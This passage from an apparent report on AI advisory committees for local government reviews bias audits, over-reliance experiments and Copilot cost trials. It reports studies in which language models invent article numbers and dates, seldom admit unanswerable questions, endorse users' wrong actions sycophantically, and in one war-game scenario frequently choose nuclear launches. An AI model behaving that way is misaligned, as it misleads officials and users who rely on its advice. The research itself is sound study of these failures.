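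The two GPT models and Claude averaged about 4.6 for closeness, and the Llama models between 3.75 and 4.0. Texts about procedural changes and European Union directives scored highest, averaging 4.53 across the models, because such bills follow familiar patterns. A bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution scored 3.93. The models could produce plausible general reasons for the bill but were unlikely to know the local politics behind it.

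These scores measure how well a model can guess the arguments made by a bill's supporters. A legislator also needs the arguments against the bill, and the official reasons for it may not be the real ones. The scoring model tended to give longer texts higher scores and never gave a score below 3, so serious errors may have lowered a text's score very little.

Strong and weak models had trouble with largely the same bills. Adding models to a committee therefore doesn't fill these gaps in knowledge, and agreement among the models can hide them.

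Dutch evidence suggests that adding a model trained for the local language may not improve a committee's advice. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam on factual accuracy, honesty about limits, social bias, cost, energy use and openness about training data. No model was best at everything. GEITje and Fietje, two models built for Dutch, received the lowest of five grades for factual accuracy, so in a simple vote they would often outvote better members or split the result.

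However, the factual questions were machine translations of general English tests. They measure how well a model answers in Dutch but very little of what it knows about the Netherlands, so a weak Dutch model could still know something local that the others don't. The city's advisers had ranked knowledge of Dutch culture last among ten criteria, and the benchmark also left out political bias. A model with excellent grades could therefore have the same fault that the data protection authority found in voting advice.

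Samson and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's price and its bias. They tested for stereotypes about age and disability and for unequal treatment by gender and origin in simulated hiring decisions.

A model's advice can change with the language used, even when the model writes both languages well. In Touchent's scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. A bilingual town could put its question in both languages and treat a change in the recommendation as a warning. But four of the models Touchent tested launched at least 83% of the time in every language and scenario, so comparing their answers across languages would have given almost no warning.

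### Invented facts and missing admissions

The Romanian study concludes that invented content is a greater danger to legislators than a stable ideological slant. The clearest example is Claude Haiku 4.5, which averaged 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for factual accuracy, because it supported sensible arguments with invented article numbers and wrong dates. A busy legislator may trust such a text because it is professionally structured. The study shows that invention is a serious problem on real bills, but it didn't measure ideological slant in the models' texts, so it can't establish which danger is greater.

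A committee is more likely to catch this fault than any other. Špecián's point about invented court rulings also applies to article numbers, so software can flag any citation that only one member gives for an official to look up. Voting on each citation would remove many inventions automatically, but also any correct citation that only one member found.

A chair model can hide disagreement among the members by copying one member's citation into the final text without mentioning that the others gave a different one or none. Even when the members agree, someone still has to read the cited article of the law and check it against the committee's claim.

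Models also invent answers to questions that have none. Samson and colleagues wrote 530 requests in Dutch that a model couldn't properly answer, for instance because they rested on a false premise or lacked essential information, and counted how often each model's response acknowledged this. GPT-5 had the highest factual score, 0.76, but its responses acknowledged the problem in only 14% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. The rate for GPT-4o was 43%. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may reward confident answers. They ran models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use.

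How often a committee admits its limits depends heavily on how it combines its members' answers. GPT-5, Mistral Large 3 and GPT-4o admitted their limits in 14%, 21% and 43% of cases respectively. If they did so independently, at least one of the three would give a warning in 61% of cases, but a majority would do so in only 15%. A simple majority vote would therefore be about as bad as GPT-5 alone and much worse than GPT-4o alone. A committee that passes on any member's warning would warn more often than any of the three alone, though it would also raise some false alarms.

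Samson and colleagues used a small committee of models to mark these answers, and a combination of three agreed best with human markers. Deciding whether a text admits ignorance is a much narrower task than advising a city, but the result gives some support for using several models to check advice, even where they add little to the advice itself.

### Four readings of the same documents

Before anyone recommends a policy, someone must usually work out what a set of documents says. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge compared four ways of doing this with 63 United Nations documents about AI. In the first, five human experts read the documents closely, labelled important passages and grouped the labels into themes. In the second, a statistical program looked for words that often appear together. In the third, an analyst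 worked through the documents with a customised version of GPT-4. In the fourth, a program automatically sent every document to a GPT model.

The statistical program produced 14 rough topics without supporting quotations. The analyst working with GPT-4 produced 713 labels, each tied to a quotation that a person could check, and the researchers grouped these into 12 themes. The automatic program produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine. All four methods found the same broad subjects, such as human rights and security, but the experts noticed assumptions and connections that the documents did not state.

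Turobov and Coyle found no technical reason to always prefer one method. Close reading is slow but catches more than the statistical program, which is cheap and gives a rough overview. They recommend having an analyst work with a model, but an office that isn't allowed to send documents to an outside company can't use a commercial model for this. Someone has to weigh these considerations and take responsibility for the choice.

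The researchers wrote the rules for reducing 57 themes to nine, so they decided which ones to keep, much as a chair model decides which points reach the final text. Adding committee members gives the chair model more material to merge, and the town still needs a person to decide what the model may leave out.

### Comparing models with human advisers

An audit that finds bias in a model doesn't show that a human adviser would do better. AlgorithmWatch accepts that bias and hidden influence have always been risks in government. Loi cites a 2018 experiment by Hanel and colleagues in which American Democrats and Republicans agreed more with a saying when they thought it came from a politician in their own party. A human researcher replying to Esken's office might also have picked the evidence that suited the SPD.

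A fair test would give human advisers and models the same questions, documents and deadlines, and the markers would not know who wrote each answer. It would also vary the same details for both. Some human advisers would receive Esken's email and others Merz's, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose of the test. Several people would have to answer each question, because experts disagree. Jensen and colleagues left human answers out of their nuclear test for this reason, and list them as future work. They cite an earlier war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options and used older models.

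The result would also depend on the choice of human adviser. Turobov and Coyle's standard was close reading by five experts, which a small town can't afford. The town's real alternative may be one officer spending an afternoon with a search engine. The comparison should also test the complete committee, including the chair model's final text, because most of these audits tested models one at a time.

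Even if a committee of models were only as biased on average as human officers, it would be riskier, because a committee that every town consults can push them all the same way, while different officers' prejudices partly cancel out. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials may mistake the resulting uniformity for a consensus. Politicians can also ask about a human adviser's career and party, but a model's training is mostly secret.

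Models have the advantage of being far easier to audit than human advisers. In an afternoon, a town can ask a committee of models the same question under fifty different letterheads before relying on its advice. This would not work with a transport economist, because she would remember having been asked before.

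## Experiments on people who receive the advice

A bad recommendation does little harm if the councillor who reads it notices the fault and rejects the advice. Experiments can measure how often people do this, because the researchers choose the advice, know the right answer and record what each person decides. The researchers look mainly for over-reliance, which means following advice more than its accuracy warrants.

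### Measuring reliance

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. Someone who first disagreed with the adviser and then adopts its answer has switched. Researchers count switches to right answers separately from switches to wrong ones, since good advice should change people's minds when they are wrong.

Suppose a councillor answers 100 yes-or-no questions about the effects of past bus closures. By herself she is right on 60, the adviser is right on 80, and their errors are independent:

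| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Councillor right at first | 48 | 12 |
| Councillor wrong at first | 32 | 8 |

The councillor and the adviser disagree on 44 questions. She can't tell good advice from bad, so when they disagree she switches to the adviser's answer three quarters of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. She gains 24 right answers but loses 9 of the 12 that the adviser contradicted. She finishes with 75, a rise of 15 percentage points, so anyone who looked only at her average score would call the adviser a success. She would have scored 80 by copying the adviser every time, and 92 by switching only when it was right.

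The councillor's final answers match the adviser's on 89 questions, but the two had already agreed on 56 of those before she saw the advice. Counting all 89 would therefore overstate the effect of the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the adviser's that the person closes after seeing the advice. If the councillor expects 40 missed hospital appointments, the adviser says 100 and she settles on 70, the weight is 0.5.

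These measures need a single piece of advice and a known right answer, and conversations with a chatbot often have neither. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) asks whether someone who accepts a model's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on the model. It suggests tracking how users' positions change from turn to turn, planting errors to see who catches them, and recording whether users open the sources. Where no answer is correct, it proposes checking later whether users achieved what they wanted. But people can follow sound advice and have bad luck, so that test needs a comparison group who decided without the advice.

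### Why people over-rely on chatbots

Over-reliance is a behaviour, regardless of how a person feels about the adviser. An officer who distrusts a chatbot but copies its wrong figures into a report has still over-relied on it.

Ibrahim and colleagues think fluent conversation makes this more likely. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions and expresses sympathy seems competent and well-meaning. Its answers have the structure, citations and confident tone of an expert's report, and it states invented facts in the same tone as true ones. Training adds to the problem because the people who rate answers for developers often prefer confident ones, right or wrong. Since one chatbot answers questions on every subject, a user who finds it good on pensions may expect it to be as good on buses.

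Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence, long predates chatbots. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People either act on a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A councillor makes the first error by accepting a wrong subsidy figure, and the second by never thinking of the hospital because the committee's text left it out. Counting switches detects only the first error, so it misses questions that nobody thought to ask.

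*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip their own checks especially often under mental strain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they thought well of AI or if the correction took extra effort. A town would create a similar obstacle if its officers could approve a committee's recommendation with one click but had to fill in a form to reject it.

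### Officials and caseworkers

Research on public decisions began with simpler algorithms than language models. In one set of experiments, people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency to follow advice that fits one's prejudices is called selective adherence. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants didn't find it, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits had made them more careful.

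Selective adherence could be a particular problem with committees. When the models disagree, a prejudiced official can choose the answer that suits them and truthfully say that a model recommended it, whereas a single model gives them only one answer to accept or reject.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set each chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

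| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor chatbots raised caseworkers' average accuracy, as in the councillor's case. But on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by two thirds. A client with a simple question could therefore be worse off because the caseworker had a chatbot.

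The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised their accuracy from 22% to only 65%. Once a chatbot was more than about 80% accurate, the caseworkers would have scored higher by copying it every time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". A chatbot that the company Nava built for such caseworkers scored 85% on the questions, so the plateau already affects real products.

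This is a serious argument for delegating some judgements, at least on questions that a rule book can answer, and it gets stronger as models improve. But the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. In an office, they could check the rule book whenever the chatbot's answer surprised them, which should reduce both kinds of mistake. A councillor deciding whether to close a bus route can't make the same check, because no rule book contains the answer.

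Professional training may offer some protection against wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong recommendations. After adjustment for other differences, cadets followed the wrong recommendation an estimated 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. The difference could come from training, from selection or from cadets taking the task more seriously.

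The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that motivation affects automation bias. Of the studies it covers, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Experiments with online workers may therefore overstate automation bias among officials. However, experts who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than they normally do, and the caseworkers in Gosciak's study followed wrong suggestions despite averaging four years of experience.

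### Several advisers at once

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer to a simple visual question after everyone else in the room had given it. They did so much less often when even one other person dissented. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether several AI advisers have a similar influence on people, using 348 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site.

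Each person judged 50 profiles on one of three tasks: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see a partner again. They answered, read the advice and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, and each was right on 70% of the profiles. GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation but did not make the judgements itself.

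Three advisers helped slightly more than one. In the income task, people's final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no clear difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers gave no statistically reliable improvement over one in any task, although people had five explanations to read. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone didn't change accuracy or reliance either.

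Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table shows how often people with five advisers gave up their own answer when the majority disagreed with it:

| Task | Vote | Switched to a right majority | Switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5–0 | 99% | 80% |
| Income | 4–1 | 80% | 49% |
| Income | 3–2 | 31% | 32% |
| Reoffending | 5–0 | 68% | 42% |
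| Reoffending | 4–1 | 35% | 50% |
| Reoffending | 3–2 | 22% | 16% |
| Dating | 5–0 | 63% | 56% |
| Dating | 4–1 | 43% | 38% |
| Dating | 3–2 | 24% | 33% |

When five advisers agreed on a wrong answer about income, people who had been right gave up their answer four times out of five. One participant in the reoffending task wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", while others treated the majority as a sensible guide to the right answer. Pressure and trust in the majority may both have influenced people, and such trust is often reasonable, since unanimous advisers were usually right.

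A lone dissenter made people less likely to switch their answers in the reoffending and dating tasks, but didn't reliably improve their choices about when to switch. In the reoffending task, people followed correct majorities far less often when one adviser dissented, but followed wrong majorities no less often. Among people who had disagreed with the majority, final accuracy fell from 67% after a unanimous vote to 37% after a 4–1 vote. The figures for wrong majorities are noisy because each task had only about 30 people with five advisers, but they give little support to the idea that a dissenter helps people reject bad advice and keep good advice.

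A 3–2 vote among the advisers lowered people's confidence and left their accuracy unchanged. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. The vote may also have carried very little information about the right answer. Even if the advisers' errors were independent, the majority in a 3–2 vote would be right only as often as a single adviser, and the advisers probably split on profiles that were harder than average. People who mostly kept their own answer may therefore have understood the vote quite well.

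The experiment can't show whether a committee should reveal its members' disagreements, because everyone saw every adviser's answer. A direct test would show one group only the majority's answer and another group the full vote on the same profiles. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) came closer to this test, using two advisers. In two randomised experiments with 428 and 516 people, participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. All saw an AI model's recommendation, and some also saw a second opinion on every review.

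With a second opinion, people followed the AI model less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right, so their accuracy didn't change significantly. The second opinion often contradicted the model when the model was right, and people couldn't tell which disagreements to take seriously. They also took longer to decide. The results were similar whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI model.

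On questions with a right answer, showing people the members' disagreement has made them more independent but not more accurate. The result might differ if the display also explained what the disagreement means. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three displays: the members' separate answers, the same answers with the size of the majority and an estimate of confidence, and a single combined answer with the full vote available. They leave this test to future research.

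A unanimous vote needs explaining too. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. A councillor could likewise mistake agreement among nine models for nine independent judgements. Pamuk's case for publishing dissent on questions of value doesn't depend on accuracy, so these experiments don't weaken it.

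### Personal advice and sycophancy

People who ask a language model about their own lives follow much of its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, chosen to represent the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it.

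Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. More than 60% followed advice even when the stakes were high. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Following advice this often isn't necessarily over-reliance, because the advice may have been good. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone read them. Some people may also have been advised to do what they already intended, or may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. The high-stakes result is more worrying, because people should check advice more carefully when a mistake would do them more harm.

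The advice didn't make people happier than talking about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. By the second session, the difference had disappeared. A single conversation may be too little to change someone's well-being, and useful career advice could take years to have an effect.

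Sycophancy is a danger that users can't easily notice, because it feels like good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models on average took the writer's side 51% of the time. Reddit users may be harsh judges, but the models also endorsed 47% of plainly questionable actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

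Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had used the other model, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels.

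People trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, so training models on users' ratings may make the problem worse. It made no difference whether the replies sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants thought a person had written them. An exploratory analysis in a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason for the effect: the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view.

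The experiments compared two kinds of advice but had no group that received no advice, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people humbler. The researchers also measured people's stated intentions soon after the conversation, so it is not known how many of them later apologised.

A committee would probably not prevent sycophancy, since all its members would hear the same one-sided account. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who considered their source objective. Four models from four companies could easily look more objective than one, though no experiment has tested a sycophantic committee. A person who wants a fairer answer might do better to ask how the other party would describe the quarrel.

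### What remedies gain and cost

*Trusting the Tool* reviews research showing that asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance. But Lu and colleagues note that remedies of this kind also make people reject more good advice. The protection is also incomplete, since everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment decided first, and those judging incomes still gave in to most unanimous wrong majorities. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without deciding first.

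Deciding before seeing the advice also takes about as long as deciding without an adviser. A councillor with thirty recommendations to decide on in a morning can't do this for all of them, and saving time was much of the reason for using a committee of models. She could do it only for decisions that would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

Another remedy is to make the adviser explain its answers. Explanations can increase over-reliance, because a fluent one makes a wrong answer more convincing, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. If the committee shows how it divided the subsidy by the number of passengers, an officer can check the sum quickly. An explanation of why patients would find other transport is just as easy to read but much harder to check. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference overall between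 decisions made with and without explanations.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI system when its justification was poor. But noticing poor justifications helps people little when a model writes a good justification for bad advice.

Stated uncertainty is quicker to read than an explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. These phrases are only useful if the model expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that language models can't yet express their uncertainty reliably. In AlgorithmWatch's experiment with the two German politicians' offices, the model reached opposite conclusions with "medium" confidence each time. A committee can use its vote to measure uncertainty instead, but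 shared errors make that unreliable too.

In Lu and colleagues' research, second opinions worked best when people could choose whether to ask for one. In their third experiment, with 336 people, this option didn't lengthen decisions on average. People who used it at least once over-relied less than comparable people without it, and they didn't reject more good advice, but this pattern appeared only when the second adviser usually agreed with the first. People who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful to begin with, although the researchers tried to compare similar people. The result supports giving a councillor one answer and a button that shows the rest, provided she still uses the button after a year.

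### Loss of skill

Every remedy depends on the person being able to recognise a bad answer, and years of taking advice may weaken that ability. Ibrahim and colleagues compare chatbots with calculators. People who use calculators may become slower at mental arithmetic, but this matters little because calculators are almost always right and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Chatbots make more mistakes, and people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement, the skills they would need to catch those mistakes.

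Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the evidence of harm from over-reliance and dependence still consists largely of isolated cases. Some experiments do show poor learning. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people with fluent help from a model felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. That would make it hard for people to notice their own loss of skill. But failing to learn something new is different from losing an old skill. To detect that loss, researchers must test people before they start using a model and again, without it, months or years later. Gosciak and colleagues assessed their caseworkers only once, so their results can't show how a year of using the chatbot would affect them.

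Better models would make errors rarer but could also make the remaining errors harder to find, since a reader who has seen 200 sound recommendations has little reason to suspect the next. A town could test whether its officers are losing skill by having them decide a few past cases each year without the committee. If their answers got worse while the committee's recommendations stayed good, the town could rely less on them to notice when the committee is wrong.

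## Field trials and the claimed cost savings

Testing officers' skills and checking a committee's recommendations both take staff time, which any estimate of the committee's cost must include. The estimate must also distinguish the cost of producing the advice, the staff time it saves and any resulting fall in government spending. A department could buy advice for a few pounds and save each officer half an hour a day without reducing its total spending.

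### The price of one question

Suppose the town asks five models whether to close the bus route. Each model reads 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words) of accounts, passenger counts and letters, and writes an answer. It then reads all five answers and writes a second one. A chair model reads the documents and all ten answers and writes the recommendation. Each answer takes 5,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are visible text and 4,000 are reasoning that the model writes first. The companies charge for both. The prices are those listed in December 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's price list.

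| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 36 cents | 40 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 36 cents | 40 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 9 cents | 10 cents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | 18 cents | 20 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | 13.5 cents | 15 cents |
| Chair model (Claude Fable 5.2) | $8 / $40 | 44 cents | – |

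The total is about $2.82, roughly eight times the price of one answer from Claude Fable 5.2. Even if every model wrote ten times as much reasoning and text, and the others still read only the short answers, the total would be about $16. Adding a hundred web searches to the original $2.82 would cost another $1 at OpenAI's rate, plus the cost of reading the results, bringing the town's bill to roughly £3.

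Five human experts who each spent 20 hours reading, meeting and writing, at an assumed £60 an hour, would cost the town £6,000, two thousand times as much as the committee of models. The cost would be lower with volunteers and higher if the town also paid staff to organise the meetings. But the town would be more likely to have one officer spend an afternoon on the work. Four hours at an assumed £40 an hour, including pension and office costs, would cost £160.

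### Checking and mistakes

The price of the models is only the first part of the bill. The full cost of a recommendation is

$$(mr+1)\,c + hw + eL$$

$m$ is the number of members, $r$ the number of rounds and $c$ the average price of an answer. The chair model gives one more answer. The officer spends $h$ hours checking at an hourly cost of $w$. The last term is the chance $e$ that the town acts on a wrong recommendation, multiplied by the loss $L$ if it does.

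In the bus case, the 11 answers cost about 27p each, or £3 in total. That pays for four and a half minutes of the officer's time, so any longer check costs more than the models. If the officer takes three hours to look up the citations, redo the sums and ask the hospital about its patients, the check costs £120 and the checked recommendation costs £123. This is a fiftieth of the price of the five experts, but not much less than the £160 for an officer working without models. Cheaper models would save the town at most £3.

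Adding a member to the committee costs more in staff time than in computing. One more member over two rounds adds about 54p to the models' bill, and another £6.67 if the officer spends ten minutes reading its answers. A chair model can combine the members' answers into a single text, which avoids the extra reading but may hide a disagreement between them.

The same pattern appeared in a real project, in which British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 public responses to a review of the water industry. According to *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025), the tool grouped the responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. The checking cost more than the tool at any wage above £10.91 an hour, which was less than the British minimum wage for adults. Together, the tool and the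 checking still cost much less than weeks of sorting by hand.

Twenty-two hours allows less than 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have reread them all. Their confidence in the rest depended on the tool's test results. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* reports that Consult matched two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. These figures can't both count exact matches on the same responses. If the tool matched each group on 83% of them, it would match both on at least 66%, so the groups would match each other at least that often. The 83% may count a match with either group, which is an easier test. Consult also only summarised what the public had written, and checking a recommendation takes more judgement.

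Whether checking is worth the money depends mostly on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose 20% of the committee's recommendations are wrong and three hours of checking catches half of the errors. The table compares closing the bus route, where a mistake would cost £20,000, with choosing a park bench, where it would cost £300.

| | Bus route | Park bench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | £3 | £3 |
| Checking | £120 | £120 |
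| Expected loss after checking | £2,000 | £30 |
| **Total with checking** | **£2,123** | **£153** |
| Expected loss without checking | £4,000 | £60 |
| **Total without checking** | **£4,003** | **£63** |

Under these assumptions, checking pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than £1,200. The town can reasonably accept the advice on benches unchecked. If it also leaves the advice on bus routes unchecked, it saves £120 but adds £2,000 to its expected loss. An officer who spends the three hours but catches only one mistake in forty reduces the expected loss by £100, which is less than the £120 the checking costs.

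The saving from dropping checks is also much easier to see than the loss. A council that stops checking thirty recommendations like the one about the bus saves £3,600 and 90 hours of work this year, while its expected losses rise by £60,000. Some of those losses may never appear in its accounts, because passengers bear them as taxi fares and missed treatment.

The same formula shows when a committee is worth more than a single model. The extra answers cost under £3, so on a £20,000 decision the committee would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a mistake by even a fiftieth of a percentage point. Price is therefore a weak objection to using committees on important questions. The stronger objections are that committees rarely beat their best member and that their answers take longer to check.

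### Minutes that staff report saving

The largest trials in the British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a single assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Staff used it mostly to draft text and summarise meetings and emails, so the results are only indirect evidence about committees that recommend decisions.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from September to December 2024, and its headline result was a saving of 26 minutes a day. Staff estimated in a survey how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from options that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top option as 60 minutes and averaged the results. They had no comparison group.

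Only 7,115 people answered the survey, so the average saving depends heavily on who replied. It would fall to about nine minutes if the other licence holders saved nothing, though that is surely too pessimistic, since around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month. Policy teams had particular difficulty with nuance and with conflicting opinions in their sources, and handling these is a large part of giving advice.

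The service warned readers to interpret self-reported savings alongside other research on the value of such figures. In a statement to UK Parliament (2025), the minister expressed fewer reservations, describing the trial as the product of a "robust methodology" and a sign of better value for the taxpayer.

In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at individual tasks. It gave out 1,000 licences and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week. They recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The analysts then counted all the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

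The corrections cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 36 minutes. The estimate for generating an image went from 90 minutes saved to 30 minutes lost, because people discarded many of the images or would never have made them otherwise. The correction for tasks people would not otherwise have done may be too harsh, since a task that someone does only because it has become easy can still be worth doing.

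Even after these corrections, the diaries indicate a saving of about 25 minutes per respondent per working day, close to the 26 minutes in the larger trial. The match offers limited reassurance because both figures depend on people's guesses about how long they would have taken without Copilot, and only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary.

The department therefore also observed six people with Copilot and five without it doing short set tasks. An analyst marked the results out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

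| Task | Average saving in diaries | Saving when observed | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports or research | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 13 seconds | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | None | 8 minutes | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data | 36 minutes | 4 minutes lost | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The diary tasks and the set tasks weren't the same length, and eleven people are far too few for precise estimates. Still, the two methods gave opposite results for the direction of the effect on data analysis. People may remember how quickly Copilot produced a result and forget the time they spent correcting it. They also have to guess how long the task would have taken without help. People can also underestimate the saving, since they reported none on slides but made them faster when observed.

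The slides also show why speed is a poor measure on its own. Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides were much less accurate. If a colleague spends ten minutes correcting them, the department has lost time, even though the person who made the slides can truthfully report saving time.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) included a comparison group, which the earlier trials lacked. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without Copilot. After adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But it also estimated savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 minutes on writing emails, which are two of those eight tasks. Unless other tasks took longer with Copilot, the 19 minutes must be an average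 per task rather than a total for the day, so it isn't directly comparable with the 26 minutes reported in the earlier trial.

The comparison makes this the strongest of the three large surveys, though it still relied on what staff reported. Managers and colleagues often chose who received a licence, and nobody had measured how long the tasks took before the trial. Staff who were already quick with email and keen to try Copilot could therefore look as if Copilot had made them quick. The department could have avoided this problem by assigning licences at random and timing the same tasks in both groups.

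Research on tools for policy advice is at an earlier stage. Nesta, a British innovation charity, has built Policy Atlas, which finds and summarises evidence on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots of the tool that included 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. The team studied usage data, messages and short interviews with people who had completed real tasks. This is a sensible way to learn where officials find the tool useful, but it can't show whether their decisions improved, and interviews with people who finished a task miss those who gave up.

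### From minutes to money

Saving staff time doesn't lower spending by itself. If 17 of a town's officers each save 26 minutes a day, together they save about one full-time officer's working day. But the town's wage bill falls only if it cuts a post, leaves a vacancy unfilled or avoids overtime, and it still has to pay the licence fees. The town can instead use the time to do more or better work, which may be valuable but doesn't reduce spending.

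The trials provide little evidence about how people used the time they saved. At the Department for Business and Trade, some used it for work they considered more important, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any rise in productivity. The evaluation found no robust evidence of a rise either, though it had collected little data on the question and left value for money to a separate assessment.

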